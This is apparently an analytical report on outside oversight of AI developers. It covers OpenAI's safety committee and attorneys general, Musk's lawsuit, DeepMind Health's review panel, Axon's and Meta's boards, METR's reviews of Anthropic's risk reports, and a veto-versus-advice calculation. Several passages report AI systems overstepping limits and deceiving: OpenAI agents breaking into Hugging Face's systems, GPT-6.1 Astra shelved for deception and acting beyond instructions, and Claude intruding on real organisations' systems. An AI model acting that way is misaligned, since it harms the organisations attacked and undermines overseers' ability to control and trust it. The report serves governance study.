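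Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said managers had never resisted. This is better evidence of outside restraint than Google, Meta or Anthropic can offer. However, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and managers who accepted a request may already have had doubts. The committee has not had to overrule a chief executive determined to go ahead.

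The committee also needs to hear about problems early. OpenAI's staff had several warnings in the months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a security test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. If it had known, it could have demanded better monitoring. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

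The foundation has no known staff to help the committee with this work. Asked at the trial about safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC "ensures safety". Committees of directors usually rely on the company's employees, and duplicating OpenAI's laboratories would be wasteful. But even two or three experts who worked only for the committee could read incident reports that part-time directors have no time to find.

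Not For Private Gain also checked the other promises. Its backers opposed the restructuring and call it a major loss for the public, but where they can, they credit OpenAI with complying.

| Promise | What the public knew by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and removes the PBC's directors | It still held the Class N shares |
| The safety committee has a contractual approval right | OpenAI had not published the contract |
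| The PBC supplies the foundation with staff and resources | The agreement was secret, and no oversight staff were known |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board by late October 2026 | OpenAI had not named one; two new directors had joined both boards |
| The PBC publishes a yearly report on its mission | The first report was nearly due |

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The timing was embarrassing because OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference.

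OpenAI presented the delay as its own choice, and the Safety and Security Committee is not known to have had any part in it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also attributes the decision to OpenAI. The committee may have asked for the delay, approved it or only been told of it. Managers who expect a committee to object may also act first, in which case the committee's influence would not be visible.

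Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model, but argues that no private company should be making that decision. Some customers promised to switch to Anthropic as soon as they heard, and a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. This is a stronger argument for regulation than for a veto at OpenAI, because a veto there would not bind its rivals.

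### Why an attorney general is different

A company that creates a trust or a safety panel normally chooses its first members and writes its rules, as Anthropic did. OpenAI did not choose the attorneys general and cannot replace them. Voters elect both, and state law gives them their authority over charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. That role partly makes up for the fact that the public cannot sue under PBC law.

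Under the memorandum, OpenAI must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The attorney general can hire experts to study a proposed change at the foundation's expense, and can take disputes to a San Francisco court. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

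But being notified doesn't give the attorney general a right to refuse, and nothing in the memorandum lets the attorney general halt a model directly. If the safety committee approved the hospital-hacking model in good faith, the state would need to show that OpenAI had broken a promise or that its directors had betrayed the mission. The state would also have to find out in time, and quarterly meetings are too infrequent for a launch that takes days. State lawyers also know less about AI than the engineers they would be questioning.

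Attorneys general also have interests besides AI safety. The first promise in the memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, and the preamble emphasizes the thousands of jobs it provides there. A future attorney general might care more about those jobs than about AI safety, or might use the case to attract publicity. And if OpenAI broke its promises, a court would find it hard to undo the restructuring now that investors have put in another $122 billion.

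In September 2025, after deaths linked to chatbots, both officials wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", in a letter quoted by MLex. They then secured the conditions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen still thinks the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because it has never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence against his claim, although the board lost its only known open fight with the company's management, in 2023.

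### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, a founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million in its early years, sued to enforce its mission. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge, and claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026.

Musk had three years to sue, so the date of the alleged breach was important. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this point before trial and left the question to the jury.

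On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original mission (Fortune, 2026). It also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported.

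The case therefore decided very little about enforcing a company's mission. It does show that enforcement is unreliable when it depends on a private donor, who may sue too late or, like Musk, own a competitor. The finding that Musk sued too late did not settle whether an attorney general could bring a similar claim.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave outsiders a binding say on only one question, when the company had achieved AGI. Originally, OpenAI's board alone would decide this, and Microsoft's licence did not cover technology beyond that point. This was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating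 about $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. A wrong decision by the panel could therefore have cost either company a great deal of money.

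Two powerful companies agreed to be bound by an outside panel because each distrusted the other's judgement and neither could get better terms by refusing. Creating the panel also settled who would decide when AGI had arrived. No account of DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google explains who would have made that decision.

The panel would have done little for public safety, though, because it could not consider whether OpenAI had reached AGI until OpenAI declared that it had, and it had no power to restrict a system it had verified. The 2025 terms also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, so verification would no longer have kept the most powerful systems from Microsoft. It is unclear whether the companies' current contract still includes the panel. This may soon matter, because Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have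 a system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

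## What have advisory boards, ethics boards and outside reviewers achieved?

Outside bodies have improved how technology companies test and explain their products, and one of them helped keep face recognition off police body cameras for about six years. But there is no public record of any of them stopping an AI research project that a company was determined to finish. There is enough evidence to compare five of them: a panel that reviewed DeepMind's health division; an advisory council that Google set up in 2019; the AI ethics board at Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces; Meta's Oversight Board; and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

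| Body | Who chose the members | What they could see | What they could decide | What changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel, 2016–18 | DeepMind | Everything in the division except confidential patient data | What to investigate and publish | A public security audit, better clinical evidence, more patient involvement | Google absorbed the division |
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, because it never met | Nothing | Nothing | Google closed it after nine days |
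| Axon's ethics board, 2018–22 | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | Nothing binding | Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras | Nine members resigned |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Meta at first, later with the board's own members | Material on each case | Whether a particular post stays up | Individual posts and many of Meta's rules | Still running |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, since 2025 | METR chooses its own staff, by agreement with Anthropic | Internal reports, and since October 2026 internal tools | What to conclude | Clearer risk reports, and the discovery of a missed incident | Continuing |

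### The panel at DeepMind Health

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, in July 2015, after doctors there approached it. In February 2016, DeepMind founded DeepMind Health and announced a panel of outside reviewers, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The division's best-known product was Streams, an app that helps clinicians spot acute kidney injury sooner. Patients had obvious reasons to worry about Google getting their medical records, and DeepMind hoped that openness would earn their trust.

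DeepMind chose all nine reviewers. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal the Lancet, and Mike Bracken, former head of the British government's digital service. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that they had wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

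DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had unusual freedom. Huppert's *A New model for oversight of technology companies* says they could look at anything except confidential patient data, signed no confidentiality agreements, and could tell the press whatever they liked. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say over its contents. They met four times a year and had a budget of £50,000 from DeepMind, which they overspent by £9,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. In its second report, the panel said it knew of only one similar arrangement, at the digital-identity company Yoti (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

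The panel spent some of its money on a security audit by an outside firm, which examined everything from the code of Streams to the physical security of the data centre. The panel published the firm's report in full, including a few failings, none of them serious. Huppert then asked Microsoft's health business whether it would do the same, and it replied that it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure.

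The panel also hired lawyers to examine DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free. Critics said DeepMind had more control over patients' data than the law allowed, and Britain's data regulator was already investigating. The panel's lawyers concluded that DeepMind Health had not broken the law. Huppert writes that the regulator later took the same view of the company, although it found serious failings at the hospital trust. DeepMind paid for the legal advice, but Huppert doubts the company knew which lawyers the panel had hired until afterwards. The panel would have published the lawyers' opinion whatever they concluded.

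The reviewers were more critical in other areas. In 2017 they found DeepMind's work with the public less coherent and less visible than its work with patients. In 2018 they told the company to be more open about how it made money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). Lovett's *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* reports that they also questioned the company's relationship with Alphabet and asked whether it might come to monopolise its field.

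Huppert credits the panel with transforming the clinical evidence for DeepMind Health's products and the way the company involved patients and the public. The panel was probably not solely responsible for the second change. DeepMind (2017) admitted that in its rush to build products with doctors and nurses it had done too little to inform patients, and it held its first large public event in September 2016, ten months before the panel's first report. Still, DeepMind had good reason to start early, because it expected the panel's nine outspoken members to write about it every summer.

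### Were the reviewers serving their own reputations?

Mallaby's account of the panel is harsh, and Sergey Brin has complained that outsiders in such roles serve their own reputations. Brin's complaint has some merit. DeepMind picked prominent people, let them talk to journalists and asked them for a public report every year, so a reviewer who wanted attention could get it by finding fault. Huppert concedes that the press sometimes exaggerated the panel's criticisms. Journalists were used to reports sanitised by companies, and took each complaint as a hint of something worse.

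But the panel published a security audit and a legal opinion that were both largely in DeepMind's favour, which suggests its members were not hunting for headlines. Concern for reputation can also make reviewers more careful, because someone known for integrity has a lot to lose by approving a product that later harms patients. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel's "unfettered access", budget and freedom from confidentiality agreements, and urged other companies with sensitive data to copy the idea.

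The panel's worst weakness was that it could see only one division of a much larger group. Its members had no confidentiality agreements, so they could hear anything about DeepMind Health but nothing about Alphabet's secret plans. A decision made at Alphabet ended the panel. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the division's applied work, while DeepMind kept the research. DeepMind explained that a panel designed for a British business would probably not suit a global one. According to Huppert, neither part of the division has used an equivalent approach since.

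Five months earlier, the reviewers had raised concerns about DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet. They were right to worry, but raising the issue made no difference because their agreement was with a division that its owner could reorganise. A right to be told about changes of ownership, or a promise that the panel would move with the product, might have kept the panel going. Huppert calls it "an excellent experiment" with mixed results, and thinks the public needed more time to get used to its work. He also asks why the public should have accepted nine people chosen by DeepMind as its representatives.

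### Google's nine-day council

Google's next attempt failed much faster. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to advise Google on difficult questions about AI, such as face recognition and fairness. Google chose the members, who would have had no decision-making power.

Two appointments to Google's council immediately drew objections. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and her appointment annoyed people who had recently campaigned against Google's work on military drones. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, gave up his seat. On 4 April Google closed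 the council, saying it could not work as intended, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Supporters of James's appointment argued, reasonably, that AI affects people of every political view and that a council made up only of people Google's staff found agreeable would have represented the public poorly. The employees replied that a person who, in their view, did not respect a vulnerable group should not advise on fairness towards it. A longer selection process, with some role for people outside Google's management, might not have settled that dispute, but it would at least have given the council defenders. Instead, Google picked all the members and could close the council as soon as they became an embarrassment.

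Google's employees had far more influence over the outcome than the council ever had over Google. Like the council, they had no formal powers, but Google needed them to keep working. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that they depended on their staff too, when most of the staff threatened to leave with Altman.

### Axon's face recognition and Taser drones

Axon's board shows both how much and how little a purely advisory body can achieve. Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, set it up in 2018. Its members were academics, civil-liberties advocates and people with police experience. Axon was to consult the board about sensitive products before launching them, but could reject its advice.

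In June 2019 Axon's ethics board published its first report, which concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. A false match could lead an officer to stop, or even shoot, the wrong person. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras. Because the company supplied most large American police forces, this decision probably had at least as wide an effect as detailed rules in a single contract would have had.

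Axon gave up relatively little, because it had no face-matching product ready to sell. It also kept the commitment only as long as it wanted to. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the ethics board, criticised Axon for going ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting. The board itself could not object, because it had been gone for more than three years.

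The board broke up in a dispute over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon had asked the members to consider a small trial by police, and in May 2022 they advised against it by eight votes to four. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones, guided by a network of cameras, to stop such attacks. The plan was much bigger than the trial the board had just rejected, and Axon had not properly consulted the members about putting armed drones in schools.

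Nine of the board's eleven or twelve members (accounts differ) resigned on 6 June. Smith had paused the project the day before the resignations became public. The members had already been objecting in public, so the board deserves some of the credit for the pause, but it is impossible to say how much because many other people disliked the idea too.

Smith could point out that children were dying and that advisers uncomfortable with weapons might never approve one. The members could answer that they had spent months studying the question, while the company had changed the plan in a few days. Axon was legally entitled to ignore them. The resignations drew attention to the drones, but they also removed the people most likely to resist the next plan. Later in 2022, Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which also gives only advice.

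### Meta's Oversight Board has both kinds of power

Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, but only about content. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta can refer cases itself. If the board overturns Meta's decision, the company must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly, usually within 60 days.

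In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on his Facebook page. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video, and it did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined, though a suspension would have affected him much more than the loss of one old video.

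There is no public record of Meta defying a ruling on a post. Its record on recommendations is weaker, though still fairly good for advice. By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had implemented or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That figure includes changes Meta had only begun, and it gives a small improvement to a notification the same weight as a major change in policy.

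In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, so most of its influence has to come from its recommendations and from Meta's willingness to treat similar posts the same way. Its defenders can argue that a few dozen carefully reasoned decisions help Meta's moderators more than thousands of hurried ones would. Critics have accused the board of avoiding the most controversial subjects.

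Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta appoints the trustees, who pay for a separate company that employs the board's staff. Meta cannot take this money back, so it could not punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting salaries the next month. The trust therefore protects members' independence for longer than an annual grant would, but the money will eventually run out, and only Meta is likely to replace it.

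In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Its Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights. As with Axon's drone announcement, this was a large decision that the chief executive cared about, and the outside body learned of it too late to influence it. Meta lets outsiders overrule it on single posts because each post is worth almost nothing to the company. It has never offered the board a vote on a new AI model, which may be worth billions of dollars.

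### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has no power over Anthropic's decisions, but it checks a leading laboratory's own argument that its models are safe, which the other four bodies did not attempt. Anthropic writes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models, and METR publishes reviews of those reports. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that later led to a catastrophe. It shared drafts of its report with METR, both with and without redactions, and both the report and the review changed during the exchange.

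METR was less satisfied with the next report it examined, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR published one review of the original report and another that took the planned changes into account, with a list of the differences. METR expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public report. Readers could therefore see what effect the criticism had, which is rare with private advice. The criticism improved the argument, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

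The review of 20 October 2026 is about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

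The difference between those two reasons matters because if a model is safe only because it is weak, the next one may not be, and Anthropic was improving its models quickly. Readers who saw only the headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed this. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody outside the company could have learned that without access to the internal report.

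However, that report was all the reviewers had. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed any part of it or blocked its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic behaved well, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

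### More access and more secrets

Anthropic then changed the terms by giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review. Six METR staff received company laptops, office desks and internal tools, and Anthropic compared the team to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It can still require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, including customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

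The comparison with bank inspectors is helpful, but it makes METR's arrangement with Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank inspector works for a regulator that can impose fines or restrict the bank's business, and the bank cannot make the inspector leave. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. They can publish an unwelcome conclusion, and Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement soon afterwards, but it would face no other penalty.

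METR published the first results on 5 November. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The disagreement is serious because an early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare before the danger arrives, and METR's conclusion came almost four months after 15 July.

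METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

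Anthropic's reason for secrecy is a good one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous, but secrecy also protects information that is worth money. DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish everything they learned, so people withheld some information from them. METR learns much more but can publish less of it. No arrangement so far has given outsiders a company's most sensitive secrets and let them publish what they like, and a sensible company would probably never agree to one.

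The best evidence that METR's presence matters came about by accident. Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems found only three of the four. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained the fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff found the gap before METR had read the missing records, because they had to organise the material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

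### Evaluators at other companies

Other companies and evaluators have begun to copy the arrangement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. Accenture meets that condition less well than METR does, because it has a business partnership with Anthropic and sells services built on Claude.

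Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment, which it made with other companies under a White House accord. Mowshowitz hopes the programme will be a step towards the original promise.

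Earlier access is probably the most useful thing these agreements could provide. Evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were active much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the dates support its argument. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

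An outside evaluator based at OpenAI might have understood the agents' strange network traffic sooner than the company did. But OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and still let the test continue. An evaluator who disagreed could have argued with them, written to the board's safety committee, and eventually published a report, but only OpenAI's own people could have ended the test.

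## When is a veto better than advice?

Giving an outside panel a veto over AI releases is worthwhile if managers would otherwise ignore sound warnings about very serious dangers. Advice is better if the dangers are modest or the panel often objects to safe models. Both arrangements depend heavily on how good the panel is, which the company largely determines when it sets the panel up.

### Designing the panel

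Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. They mostly set out options and trade-offs, because they think the right design depends on the company.

An ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles, and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a model or publish research one of the most important points at which to intervene. Helping with risk assessments can backfire if the company's own teams then check less carefully. Reviewing risk management is most useful at a company with no internal audit team, but it takes time and skills that part-time members often lack.

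A board can be external or internal. An external board is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. It could also serve several companies and learn from each. But it takes longer to find out what is happening inside a company, and few companies are likely to agree to one. An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and its members may damage their careers by opposing a popular project.

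The company usually chooses the board's first members. Schuett and colleagues suggest a special committee for this, since a bad choice can destroy the board at once, as Google's did in 2019. They think the board should choose later members, and that nobody should lose a seat over a decision on the merits. A small board reaches agreement more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more. Senior people get managers' attention more easily, which is especially useful if the board can only advise.

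A board's voting and meeting rules can determine what it achieves. A board that needs a very large majority or quorum will tend to do nothing, and one that only the company can convene cannot react to an emergency. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the company could still break the contract and accept the legal consequences.

They prefer to fund the board through a trust, several years in advance, as at Meta's Oversight Board. Information is harder to secure than funding. Managers may withhold bad news, send it late or bury it in a long document, while whistleblowers may be too negative, so the board needs several sources that it can check against each other.

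A company that gives its panel a veto has more reason to pick agreeable members, and to be careful about what it shows them, than one that only asks for advice. Rules on membership and access to information are therefore more important when the panel's vote is binding.

### Pressure from staff and suppliers

Schuett and colleagues list employees among the people who might make a company listen to its ethics board, because employees can threaten to leave. Seven months later, OpenAI's employees used that threat against the directors who had fired Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers an explanation.

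The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies gradually give up their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it expects to make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one sale will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

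OpenAI and Anthropic designed their early structures to resist this kind of shareholder pressure. But both companies also gave shares in future profits to employees and large technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These superstakeholders want profits as much as ordinary investors do, and they can cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft withdrew its servers.

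The chapter considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. An independent body, perhaps one like Anthropic's trust, would have to judge the results. But such awards typically depend on three years of performance, and a mistake in AI research might cause harm much later. A company could also borrow from investors who care about its mission, then pay staff in cash. It could issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or take cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Finding enough investors willing to lend on those terms would be difficult.

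Protecting a safety panel from shareholders is therefore not enough. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2026) argues that the law should make nonprofits that control companies more independent of investors. At an AI laboratory, that independence would have to extend to engineers with valuable shares and suppliers with large stakes. Blocking a model may make those engineers poorer, so the panel should explain its reasons to them early, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

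### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when a veto does more good than advice. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of planned releases that are dangerous | 0.05 |
| d | Share of dangerous releases to which the panel objects | 0.6 |
| f | Share of safe releases to which the panel objects | 0.1 |
| g | Share of sound objections that managers would heed as advice | 0.5 |
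| b | Share of mistaken objections that managers would heed as advice | 0.1 |
| H | Harm avoided by preventing a dangerous release | $10 billion |
| C | Cost of blocking a safe release | $300 million |

A veto changes the outcome only if the panel objects and managers would have gone ahead anyway. It therefore beats advice when

q·d·(1−g)·H > (1−q)·f·(1−b)·C

Suppose companies plan 1,000 releases, of which 50 are dangerous. The panel objects to 30 of the dangerous releases. Managers would heed 15 of those objections if they were only advice, so a veto stops 15 more dangerous releases. The panel also objects to 95 of the 950 safe releases. Managers would heed an average of 9.5 of those objections as advice, so a veto blocks another 85.5 safe releases. Compared with advice, the veto prevents $150 billion of harm at a cost of $25.65 billion. For each planned release, that is $150 million of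 harm prevented at a cost of $25.65 million.

Now suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, and hospitals, patients and other outsiders the rest. For its owners, H is $1 billion, and the veto saves them $15 million per planned release while still costing $25.65 million. Even owners who are careful and understand the danger are therefore better off with advice, although society as a whole is better off with a veto. With these numbers, owners would prefer a veto only if they had to bear more than about 17 per cent of the harm. Laws that made AI companies pay for more of the damage they cause could make owners more willing to accept one.

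Whether a veto is better than advice also depends on how often managers heed sound objections. Even with $10 billion at stake, advice would be better for society if they heeded more than about 91 per cent of them. Managers may sincerely believe they do, and outsiders will struggle to check.

The invented numbers are pessimistic because a 5 per cent chance of $10 billion in harm means the average release would do more harm than good. Even a panel that objected at random would nearly break even. If only 1 per cent of releases were dangerous, the veto would come out slightly ahead, by $30 million to $26.7 million.

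The calculation uses the same value of C for owners and society, but customers also lose when a panel blocks a useful model. If blocking a safe model that helps to discover medicines cost society $3 billion, the veto would cost $256.5 million per planned release, and advice would be better. However, the calculation also leaves out that an objection often only postpones a release, which costs less than losing it.

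The calculation also assumes that a veto leaves everybody's behaviour unchanged. Managers who need approval may test more carefully or hide bad results, and panel members may object more or less often once they have real power. The calculation also uses averages, but a society might reasonably accept a worse average outcome to avoid a catastrophe it could not undo.

### Could outsiders do too much?

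Sergey Brin's complaint that outsiders serve their own reputations is more worrying when they have a veto, since an adviser who wants attention can only embarrass the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, similarly argue that mission-minded directors may not only give in to investors, as most of their critics expect, but also do too much, because they answer to nobody. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's.

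When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the company's social mission and brand. They held nine of the eleven board seats and chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, but the board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. The board thus had a veto inside a wholly owned subsidiary, something DeepMind's founders never obtained.

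The arrangement lasted about two decades without an open fight. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected. In July 2021 the directors decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licence. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever briefly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also published disappointing results.

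In June 2022 Unilever gave Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had tried to end sales in the West Bank, sued only after the deal had closed. They had cost Unilever's investors money and ended up with the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

This is a serious warning, but one case cannot show how often such arrangements fail, and Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The case also shows that the wording of a veto matters a great deal. The directors thought their responsibility for the social mission covered the decision, while Fried and Reiter think the decision went beyond the mission agreed in 2000. A panel that can block a model only for failing a listed test has much less room to pursue other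 causes. It can also publish its reasons, and its members can serve fixed terms.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Engineers who have worked on a model for a year will know far more about it than a panel that meets every few months. Schuett and colleagues suggest sending some panel members to research meetings, hiring outside experts, and employing members full-time if the work is complex and the stakes are high. But none of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work, and people with the right skills usually have other jobs.

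A panel can judge whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough without being able to build the model. In the hospital-hacking example, a panel with a veto could require the company to show that the model had passed the test, so missing results would count against release. Managers would then have a reason to answer questions quickly. An advisory board can ask the same questions, but the company loses nothing by answering after the launch. Managers could still choose flattering evidence, so a panel with a veto would also need its own sources.

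A related objection is that companies must write the rules before they understand the dangers. Ben & Jerry's agreement listed eleven social priorities, including opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows, but did not mention the subject that later caused the conflict. Google's reported 2014 agreement with DeepMind likewise left out dangerous systems short of AGI.

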